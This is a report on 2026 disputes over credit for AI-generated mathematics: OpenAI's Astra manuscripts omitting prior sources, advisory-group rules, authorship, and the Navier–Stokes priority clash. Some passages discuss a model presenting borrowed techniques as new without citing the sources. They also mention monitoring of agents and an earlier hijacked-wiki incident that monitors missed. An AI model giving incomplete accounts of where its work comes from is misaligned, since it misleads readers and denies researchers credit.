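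Blanchard could acknowledge Pilgrim in a sentence in the documentation, but that would not meet Pilgrim's request that chardet and every later version of it stay under the LGPL. Pilgrim could insist on that only while the library contained his code.

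## OpenAI's uncited mathematical sources and the rules that followed

Unlike Mark Pilgrim, who could point to a licence when he objected to the new chardet, mathematicians have no licence covering their methods. Anyone may use a published method without asking, and its author expects only a citation in return. In August 2026, mathematicians complained that OpenAI had built on their field's recent work without giving it proper credit.

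On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten new results found by an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. The model used computation worth about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI's staff and the same model then wrote up the arguments in nearly 250 pages, and the model translated each proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs are correct, but the complaint was about where some of their ideas came from.

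### The sphere-packing bound

The sphere-packing problem is to find the largest share of a space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is about 74%, as in a grocer's stack of oranges. Nobody knows the answer in a thousand dimensions, so mathematicians prove upper limits on that share, called upper bounds. The best general bound had been one from 1978, which limits the share to roughly 2^(−0.599n) when the number of dimensions, n, is large. Astra lowered that bound, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* described the result as the first improvement since 1978.

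The proof builds on a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. Take a function f on n-dimensional space, and write f̂ for its Fourier transform, which records how much of each frequency f contains. Suppose that f meets three conditions:

- f(0) = f̂(0) = 1
- f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x lies at distance r or more from the origin

Then no packing can fill a larger share of space than the volume of a ball of radius r/2. A function with a smaller r gives a better bound, but such functions are hard to find because the conditions restrict f and f̂ at the same time. The Mellin transform helps with this. If f depends only on the distance t from the origin, its Mellin transform is

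M(s) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) tˢ⁻¹ dt

and swapping f for f̂ merely replaces s with n − s and multiplies the result by a known factor. A mathematician can then work on both functions in one formula.

OpenAI's manuscript introduced this step near the top of its second page, as the first new idea in the proof. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, recognised it from Section 5 of a paper that he and Cohn had posted in 2016, which the manuscript did not cite. Miller (2026) also argued in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that the manuscript should have mentioned the work of Cohn and his collaborators earlier, so that readers could tell the borrowed ideas from the new ones.

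The missing citation matters more if much of the proof depends on that step. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends crucially on it. But Miller, who said he was "deeply impressed" by the result, compared OpenAI to an academic who proves something stunning while plagiarising less critical details.

### The non-sofic group

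In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if permutations (reshufflings) of a finite set can approximate any finite part of the group's multiplication table to any desired accuracy. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. Astra found the first known counterexample.

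The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest explained how the proof uses two earlier results, both involving its researcher Gábor Kun. They concern expanders, which are networks that can't be split into two large parts without cutting many links. In 2016 Kun showed that if a group has a rigidity condition called property (T), the finite networks approximating it break up, after negligible changes, into separate expanders. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom, of the Dresden University of Technology, showed that when the approximation is a single expander, any group whose operations commute with the first group's must also have good finite approximations, in a strong sense.

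The two theorems don't combine directly, because Kun's yields many expanders and the later one requires a single expander. Astra matched the separate pieces and extracted one suitable expander from them. It then used Thompson's group V, an infinite group that lacks the finite approximations the 2019 theorem requires. If the combined group were sofic, V would have those approximations, so the combined group is not sofic.

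Scientific American reported that neither this result nor the sphere-packing bound properly cited the earlier ideas it used, but the two cases differ. According to the Rényi Institute, the manuscript on groups named both theorems as the main inputs to this part of the argument. The problem was in OpenAI's original announcement, which said that the ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", as Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog that day.

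The sentence is defensible if read narrowly, since no one had settled Weiss's question, but it would lead most readers to believe that there had been no progress on the subject. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the papers of 2016 and 2019 showed otherwise. He blamed "the big PR machine", which he said wants to sound impressive and does not care about being fully accurate. He thought the people who prepared the manuscript had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly.

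The distinction is fair to OpenAI's mathematicians, but it is little comfort to Kun. Far more people read an announcement than a technical manuscript, including the journalists, funders and university managers whose opinion of a field can affect its funding. The Rényi Institute published its own account of Kun's contribution on 4 August.

### The charge of misconduct

Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was running roughshod over earlier researchers "in a deliberate way", and that this seemed systematic and pointed to research misconduct. In his written statement of 3 August, he was less sure about intent. He wrote that OpenAI might have been careless about citations, or its model might have digested the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the right ones. He said he would like to believe the second explanation.

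The choice between them matters to the charge. Under the US federal policy on research misconduct, plagiarism counts only if someone commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The policy excludes honest error, so an honest failure to recognise a source would not be misconduct. Recklessness is harder to rule out. When Miller searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", his 2016 paper came up first, though an hour later OpenAI's posting ranked above it. OpenAI, whose model broke a bound from 1978, could have had someone run that search.

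The evidence that the failure was systematic is weaker. Miller stopped at the second page, having decided that the same thing had probably happened to other researchers elsewhere in the document. One earlier case supports him. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ideas had gone uncredited there too. She said this would be "professional malpractice" if a human who knew the earlier results had done it. Two cases in three months suggest a pattern, but they don't show how common it is across the model's proofs.

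OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and planned small updates to the paper that week. It also changed the announcement, which now describes each result as resolving or making substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Miller had not questioned whether the results were correct. He had looked for a contact address in the document, found none, and tried to reach the company by other routes. On 16 August he added a note to his statement saying he still had no response.

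### Why Miller has no legal claim

Miller cannot sue over the missing citation. Applying a Mellin transform to a particular family of functions is a mathematical method, which neither copyright nor a patent would cover. He pointed to similar passages in the two papers, but a short mathematical statement can take only a few forms, so a court would probably find that the wording had merged with the idea and was not protected by copyright.

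Section 1202 does not help Miller either, because OpenAI's manuscript was not a copy of the 2016 paper with the names removed. Even in countries where he has a moral right to be named, that right covers his article rather than the ideas in it. OpenAI may have copied the paper to train its models. If a court finds such copying unlawful, he or his publisher might receive money, but the judgment would not add a citation to OpenAI's manuscript.

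Scholars normally enforce citation through institutions. A journal editor can hold a paper back until it cites earlier work, and a university can investigate a professor. OpenAI is a company and published the manuscripts itself, so neither a journal editor nor a university could enforce citation. Miller's remaining option was to complain in public, which works best for people who have an established position and can get a reporter's attention.

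### Rediscovery or reuse

Miller thought the 2016 paper had surely been in the training data, which is very likely because it had been freely available online for ten years. But a paper can be in a model's training data without being the source of a particular step in a proof. Mathematicians often use the Mellin transform for functions that depend only on distance, and a strong model that had learned the Cohn–Elkies conditions could have combined the two without drawing on the paper.

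Training leaves no record that would settle the matter, because it adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time and the finished model has no list of which document changed which number. OpenAI published the model's account of how it found each proof, which Miller considers scientifically crucial because it explains the key steps. The account is weaker evidence about sources, because a model can absorb a technique during training and later present it as new without any deception.

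A decisive experiment would be to retrain the model without the 2016 paper and see whether it still finds the step. For a frontier model this would be extremely expensive, and the developer would also have to find and remove later papers and lecture notes that repeat the paper's ideas.

People have a similar problem. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász describes how a colleague may hear an idea in conversation, forget the conversation and later "independently" rediscover the idea. He compares this to a language model that had the conversation in its training data. The comparison is good, but a human colleague has heard a few thousand conversations and can usually say which conferences she attended, while a model may have been trained on nearly everything published in its field.

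Thom's case is harder than Miller's because the possible source was never public. Notebookcheck reported that he and a Dresden colleague had spent months in private ChatGPT sessions working on the expander matching problem, the gap between the two theorems that Astra later closed. Thom asked OpenAI's researchers whether those sessions had entered the training data, and he has since called their answer misleading. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts when Notebookcheck reported on them. The overlap makes his question reasonable, but it does not show that Astra learned from him, since matching the pieces was the obvious next problem for anyone who had read both papers. A similar argument broke out in September over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, when Scientific American (2026) wrote that the progeny of AI's mathematical ideas is "famously difficult to trace".

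OpenAI owed Miller a citation whether its model reused his idea or rediscovered it. But Miller's accusation of misconduct depends on which happened, and so does any estimate of how original the model is. Thom's complaint depends on it entirely, because he objects to the use of private conversations.

### The advisory group's recommendations

In September OpenAI had many more results and approached several prominent mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Edward Witten and Wood. They are unpaid and have no power over what any company does.

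The group asked mathematicians what responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, says that a clear plurality of respondents supported its recommendations. The respondents chose to answer, so the result is a rough guide to opinion in the profession.

If a mathematician fully understands an AI-assisted proof and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants the usual customs to apply: a preprint, peer review and talks. Its new rules are for proofs that nobody at the company understands yet. Under the first, the company should search the literature thoroughly for ideas related to those in the proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model discovered the ideas independently. AGMAI accepts that current models may not reach the standard of attribution expected of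 a mathematician, but says this does not excuse a company from doing its best, which answers Miller's second explanation. Under this rule, Miller would only have to show that his paper came first, not that Astra had learned from it.

Several other recommendations affect credit less directly. The group wants companies to deposit results in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier for each paper and a record of later changes. Other researchers can then cite a fixed version, and anyone can see when a missing reference was added. The group also wants companies to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Prompts are relevant to credit because they may contain somebody's idea. If a person had told Astra to try a Mellin transform, that person would deserve some of the credit for trying it.

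AGMAI also asks companies to document how they chose their problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. It asks them to fund the work of understanding what they release, with existing non-profit institutions, rather than the companies, deciding who gets the money. Its main request is that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models.

### The October release

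A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI says in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it drew on the group's advice. The table compares the group's main recommendations with what OpenAI did, using the announcement and a review of the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
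|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite the first source | Bibliographies, a citation protocol and a promise of better citations in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository; the company says it is exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Publish prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Done for ten results |
| Publish the time and cost for each result | An average: about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
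| Give the number of failed attempts | About 4,000 problems attempted |
| Formalise the proofs where possible | Complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results |
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |

OpenAI told mathematicians that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to speed up the development of tools for the field, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

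OpenAI set up protocols in its GitHub repository for citations and for revising papers, a clear improvement on August, when Miller could not find an email address. GitHub keeps a dated history of changes, so readers can check whether a reference was there from the start. But OpenAI controls the repository and could rename it, move it or take it down. It also sets the rules for correcting its own citations and decides any disputes about them.

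OpenAI soon had to use the procedure for revisions. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. Fourteen more manuscripts had needed repairs by 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, who consider this normal in frontier mathematics.

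The withdrawals also show how closely the manuscripts depend on one another. The best-known result is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues counted four other papers in the release that cite it. The manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, but a paper that cites only this manuscript won't name the people who devised those methods. Human mathematicians also stop citing the people behind older methods, but this happens over decades, whereas these manuscripts all appeared on one day.

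Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last, but it cannot check whether the proof credits Miller.

### Counting the references

On the day of the release, Will DePue downloaded the bibliographies. He found 16,576 references to the work of 9,399 human authors across the 722 manuscripts. His website, *Cited by AGI*, ranks the authors by how often their work appears and links each count to the manuscripts and references behind it. DePue says he is not affiliated with OpenAI.

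The manuscripts average about 23 references each, so they cite earlier work. The site also makes the human sources more visible than a company announcement usually does. A topologist can look herself up in a few seconds and find which of the 722 manuscripts rely on her work.

The ranking is a poor measure of whose ideas mattered most. Osamu Fujino comes first with 120 citations, but they come from only 12 of the 372 problems. OpenAI often wrote several manuscripts on one problem, and each may cite the same papers. Terence Tao has 103 citations across 36 problems, and Paul Erdős has 78 across 40. Allen Hatcher's 38 citations cover 31 problems, very probably because he wrote a standard textbook on algebraic topology, which authors cite for background facts. The ranking counts a reference to a textbook the same as a reference to the theorem that made a proof possible.

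A more serious limitation is that counting references doesn't show which ones are missing. A count for the August manuscripts would have included whichever of Cohn's papers were cited, but would not have shown that the 2016 paper was missing. The references in the manuscript on groups were impeccable, so a count would have missed the problem there, which was the announcement's claim that nothing had happened for a decade. A count also can't distinguish a source that shaped the proof from one added afterwards to fill out the introduction.

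Specialists could test the citations properly with a modest amount of work. They would draw perhaps thirty manuscripts at random, list the main ideas in each, find who published each idea first, and check whether the manuscript names them where it uses the idea. Picking out the main ideas is not always easy, though. Yuen complained in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the write-up of another August result spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial step without comment, deep in the paper. Readers who can't identify the crucial step will have trouble noticing that it was published before.

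### Who should get credit for an AI proof

Citations credit the earlier work a proof uses, but they don't determine who should count as the author of the new part. OpenAI's view is that people who put their names to a proof that came entirely from an AI system would misrepresent both what the system did and what human intellectual work is. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and accept responsibility for their correctness, but they don't claim the arguments as their own. This position is honest within limits, and it also serves OpenAI's commercial interest because the company sells the system.

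The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading publisher in computer science, requires an author to be an identifiable human being who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work, according to rules quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. OpenAI's staff take responsibility but say that the model supplied the arguments, and the model is not a person. Read strictly, the rules may leave such a proof with no eligible author. In practice, people have started to name the company. The online encyclopedia MathWorld lists "Nonsofic Groups Exist" with OpenAI as its author, alongside follow-up papers from August by Fournier-Facio and by Kun and Thom.

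Juhász is less troubled than most by the competition. He argues that mathematics exists to enlarge public knowledge, so a discovery is worth having whether a person or a machine makes it, though people may still value a human proof as they value a handmade object. In his experience, scooping was common long before AI, and he thinks twice before discussing unfinished work. But he does not excuse the alleged failures of attribution, and he wants the profession to treat them separately from complaints about competition. Miller's case shows why this is sensible. A citation would have given him most of what he asked for without slowing OpenAI down, but it would do much less for someone who had spent five years on a problem that a model solved in three hours.

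Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed that person's situation at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they conclude that the profession must stop placing the highest value on the first proof of a result, particularly where anyone can easily get the argument from an AI tool. They want hiring and promotion committees to reward good questions, clear exposition, software, formal proofs and partial progress, including progress that AI-generated work later overlaps. Kun and Thom's theorems are an example of such progress. The participants also regard turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution in its own right. For large collaborations, they suggest listing who did what, as laboratory scientists do.

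These proposals would make credit depend less on being the first to prove a result, as AI becomes increasingly likely to get there before people do. They are harder to carry out than to write, because a committee can count theorems quickly but has to read an exposition to judge its quality. Harvard CMSA acknowledges that many of the changes may mean more work for faculty, at least for a time.

AGMAI and the Harvard participants give different advice on citation. AGMAI tells companies to cite the paper that introduced an idea. The Harvard participants say that a paper using a result should cite whichever references will help the reader most, while a new exposition should cite the earlier ones. The two rules can coexist, since AGMAI's governs the release of a new proof and Harvard's covers what people do with it afterwards. But a result receives most of its citations after its release, when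 the Harvard rule applies. Under that rule, a paper that uses the new sphere-packing bound in 2030 might cite a good survey article and mention neither OpenAI nor Miller.

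## The Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over unpublished work

Stephen Miller could show that he had the Mellin transform step first because his paper had been public for ten years. Researchers cannot do this with unpublished work. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, learned that OpenAI had overtaken them on a problem about how fluids move. They had worked on it for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. After hearing a rumour, OpenAI had spent about four days on it.

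### What the two groups proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid of constant density:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The first line applies Newton's second law to each small piece of fluid, and the second means the fluid does not compress. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations. A flow "blows up" if its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time.

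The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow with viscosity can blow up in three dimensions. Under its official problem statement, the institute accepts either a proof that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, or an example of a flow that breaks down under a smooth force. Smooth roughly means having no jumps or kinks at any scale. If the force did not have to be smooth, the problem would be too easy, since an infinite force can produce an infinite speed.

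Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain, had already come close. Their method combines an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows so that the total blows up. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, but the combined force was no longer smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both OpenAI and the pair of Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on this work, and both appear to have found a way to keep the force smooth.

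| Blow-up result | Viscosity | Outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by 2023 | None (Euler) | Rough |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, August 2026 | None (Euler) | Smooth |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | None (Euler) | None |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes (Navier–Stokes) | Smooth |

Zero counts as a smooth force, so OpenAI's Euler result is mathematically stronger than the pair's, although the pair had theirs first. Only the Navier–Stokes result answers the Clay Institute's question, and it leaves open whether a viscous fluid can blow up with no outside force.

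### From the breakthrough to the announcements

Buckmaster and Alpöge made slow progress for most of the year. In Buckmaster's account, which Willison (2026) summarises in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex extensively and made a breakthrough on 15 August. By 22 August they had a proof for the Euler equations, checked in Lean. Buckmaster found the first version horrendous to read, so they planned to spend some weeks on a better one.

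OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that company staff heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. Staff then set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

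OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison worked out that the agents' output on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model.

On 6 September Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI twice, and the conversations went badly. Just before midnight on 7 September he published the pair's results, with an apology for one of the three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its proof twelve hours later. It recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and said it did not intend to claim the prize. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before anyone can collect the prize.

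Over the next few days, people accused OpenAI of reading a customer's drafts, training on them, acting on gossip and cutting someone out of a paper. These are separate acts, and the evidence for each is different.

### Private drafts

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. When he asked OpenAI whether its model had been given access to those sessions, the company told him that it did not look up user data. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used the material and is not accusing anyone.

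OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work, by any means, until the pair released it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. The agents read a stored copy of the internet instead.

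No evidence contradicts this denial, but only OpenAI can check it. Brown acknowledged that the company's monitors used to cover only released products, and that no monitor had caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. OpenAI says it monitored the agents this time. An outsider allowed to inspect its records of who opened which accounts could probably settle the matter quickly.

### Training on the pair's sessions

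Buckmaster also asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions, and says he got no answer on the calls. OpenAI answered in its announcement two days later: "While unlikely, we cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

De-identification removes the details that show whose data it is. This can protect a hospital patient, whose name is the sensitive part of the record, but it does much less for a mathematician. The valuable part of a draft is the argument, and a model can learn just as much from it with the name removed. De-identification also deletes the information needed to give credit.

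OpenAI's denial about private drafts can therefore be true even if the model trained on excerpts from the sessions, since it would then have no need to look them up. OpenAI considers this unlikely but does not explain why. The dates don't exclude it, since OpenAI began training the new model 13 days after the pair's breakthrough and continued while the company's agents were working.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). This is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, but a model might learn from a draft only that a certain approach is promising, and then write a proof that looks nothing like the draft. The difference is also clearer for Euler than for Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI mathematician who had dealt with the pair, said at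 a press briefing that OpenAI solved Euler by totally different means, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The Navier–Stokes solution, however, used a method similar to the pair's. That similarity could have come from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, which both groups could read.

The simplest missing fact is the kind of account the pair used. Mills reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' material by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. If the pair's sessions were ineligible for training and OpenAI's systems correctly excluded them, OpenAI did not train the model on them. TNW listed the products and plans the pair used, along with the logs of OpenAI's agents, among the information that would resolve the dispute.

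If the sessions were eligible for training, an outside auditor trusted by both sides would have to search the data used for the new model and any earlier model it was built on, since Buckmaster cannot inspect OpenAI's data and has little reason to rely on OpenAI's own search. A search by account may fail once the names are removed, but a search for unusual formulas from the drafts could still work. A match would show that the model was trained on the drafts. Whether it relied on them is a harder question, which researchers in training-data attribution try to answer. The agents' logs might help, since they could show an agent working out the method from a published paper, but they would not show what the model had already learned in training.

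Outsiders can already do some of this tracing when the sources are public. In November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Dehaye (2026) reports in *Who owns the embedding of your mathematics?* that a preprint posted eleven days later identified an earlier documented technique behind each of the 58 steps it examined. For 48 of those steps, an earlier argument already covered the entire step. Nobody outside OpenAI could make the same comparison with private Codex sessions.

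Dehaye, a former number theorist who now helps people get their data back from online platforms, wants mathematicians to formally request the data that AI companies hold on them and analyse the replies together. He spent years investigating Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook profiles. He did much of that work with David Carroll, who used European data protection law to demand the company's profile of him. Such requests could establish what a company stores under a researcher's name. They are less promising for de-identified data, because the law does not apply to truly anonymous data, and a company can answer that it no longer knows whose data it is.

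### The rumour

OpenAI and Buckmaster agree that the company began its effort after hearing a rumour. Altman confirmed this publicly, writing that OpenAI had wanted to see whether its models could match what people online were saying about its rival's. The rumour was false. The pair had solved the Euler problem but had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether what OpenAI heard also showed it which approach to try. Buckmaster says that almost nobody else was trying to solve the Clay problem using a smooth force, and that a model would not find this approach within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI replies that it gave separate groups of agents every version of the official problem, including the two that allow a force. It turned to Navier–Stokes only after its agents had solved Euler without a force. Bubeck adds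 that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed much to the mathematics.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since the force appears in the official statement and the papers on how to use one were public. Bubeck's point about expertise is weaker, because a person can pass on a tip without understanding it. He had also told Alpöge that the proof involved "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI says in its announcement that staff chose problems, moved agents between them and guided the successful group with further prompts. It says those prompts drew on the agents' own results, and that it offered to show the pair all of them. Publishing the prompts with their dates would let other mathematicians check whether anyone steered the agents towards the pair's method.

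Even a rumour with no mathematical content is useful to a company with enough computing power. It suggests that current models can solve the problem, so spending several million dollars on computation looks more likely to pay off. Willison compares this to software security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. Scholars do not customarily cite rumours, and it is unclear what such a citation would contain. OpenAI disclosed this rumour, which is about as much as existing norms could require.

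### The offers of authorship

Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two proposals. In one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write the paper on the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found it. He says Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". Buckmaster declined both proposals.

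Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. By his account, they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He says he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic.

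These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both men describe an offer that included Buckmaster and left out Alpöge, and Bubeck's denial concerns a different paper, on Euler. Leaving out Alpöge is still hard to reconcile with Bubeck's first message to him, which Bubeck has confirmed is genuine. In that message, Bubeck promised that "all the academic accolades for this historic result" would go to both mathematicians.

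The offer was also odd because Buckmaster had not seen the proof and would have been signing a paper on a result that OpenAI credits to its agents. A month later, OpenAI argued that it is misleading for people to sign a proof made entirely by AI. By that standard, Buckmaster was right to refuse, whatever he thought of the company's motives.

During the calls, Buckmaster said he would go public, and Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says that he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he withdrew the remark at once. He has apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words", but not for the way OpenAI treated the pair's work. Altman defended him the same day. TNW noted that no independent process had tested either side's account of the calls, and none seems to have reported since.

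### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Tao (2026) posted it in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argue that AI companies treat open problems as tests for their models, while mathematicians use them to gain understanding. In the only two sentences on attribution, they write that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They don't name a company, describe a case or propose a rule.

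The complaint about haste applies more to OpenAI's August manuscripts, which omitted a reference to Miller, than to the Navier–Stokes case. Buckmaster prominently credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa on the night he published, and even said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's 166-page paper also places its construction in a line of work that includes theirs. Here haste mainly harmed the pair's own papers, which they released before making them readable.

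The declaration drew more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Howlett pointed out in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Terence Tao's signature was notable because he had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his reply, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they have not fully digested, and that ideas of what counts as understanding keep changing. He accepts that AI upsets a system that gives prestige to whoever solves a hard problem first, but compares this to satellite navigation, which made finding longitude trivial without anyone mourning the old skill. The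 comparison works for prestige but has no bearing on plagiarism, which Nguyen doesn't discuss, because a skill can lose its value without anyone taking credit for somebody else's work.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought they had wasted an opportunity. He wrote that universities and journals have rewarded people for producing papers for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at it. He argued that the medallists are among the few people with enough standing to press for a different system, but their declaration does not challenge the existing one.

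Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and a member of the advisory group on AI-generated proofs, did not sign the declaration. His main objection, in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), is that it treats problem-solving as a mere tool for understanding. Some mathematicians, himself included, see understanding as a tool for problem-solving, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. He agrees that the field is in crisis. He discloses that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group and gets free, early access to its models, but has never taken money from the company.

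### Rules for unpublished work

The advisory group's rule that companies should cite whoever introduced an idea helps only people who have published it. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026), dated 15 September, proposes protections for people who have not. Two of its nine principles deal directly with unpublished research. Andreas Thom has a personal stake in this, as the mathematician who asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions had helped OpenAI with the non-sofic group.

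One proposal is that protection should be the default. Mathematicians often can't tell in advance which idea will matter, so they can't be expected to decide in each conversation what to keep private. When researchers use AI through their institution, the AI provider should use their inputs, the outputs and any "information derived from them" only to deliver the service. It would need explicit and informed consent to use any of this for training, evaluation or its own research. The words about derived information matter because they would cover de-identified data, the category that OpenAI could not rule out.

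The other principle is that nobody should use privileged access to someone's unpublished ideas to beat them to a result. Journal referees already work under this rule. Alfes and colleagues also compare it to the ban on front-running in finance. A broker front-runs when he knows a client is about to place a large order, buys first, and profits when the price moves. Financial firms try to prevent this with information barriers between the staff who handle clients' orders and those who trade for the firm. Alfes and colleagues want similar barriers between an AI company's customer data and its own research, with data flows that an independent auditor can trace.

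This kind of barrier is harder to build inside an AI company than inside a bank. A bank can put two teams on different floors, but an AI company may use the same model to serve customers and to do its own research, so anything the model learns from customers is also available to the company's researchers. In practice, the company would have to keep unpublished research out of training altogether, as the consent rule requires.

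The principles have no legal force, and copyright would not cover the methods in a draft. The realistic way to enforce the principles is by contract, with universities refusing to buy AI services whose terms don't include them. Such contracts would not protect researchers who pay for a personal account, and they would not have stopped OpenAI from acting on a rumour circulating on the internet.

### Whether researchers will share less

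In *AI Didn't Steal the Mathematician's Work, Sam Altman Did*, the economist Baker (2026) argues on economic grounds that researchers will show unfinished work only to a few trusted colleagues if the owner of an AI system ignores a custom followed at seminars. Under this custom, someone who sees the last step a speaker is missing tells the speaker, who finishes the paper and thanks them or adds them as an author. Baker distinguishes this from copyright, under which an owner at least has a legal claim. He says he cannot judge the accusations against OpenAI.

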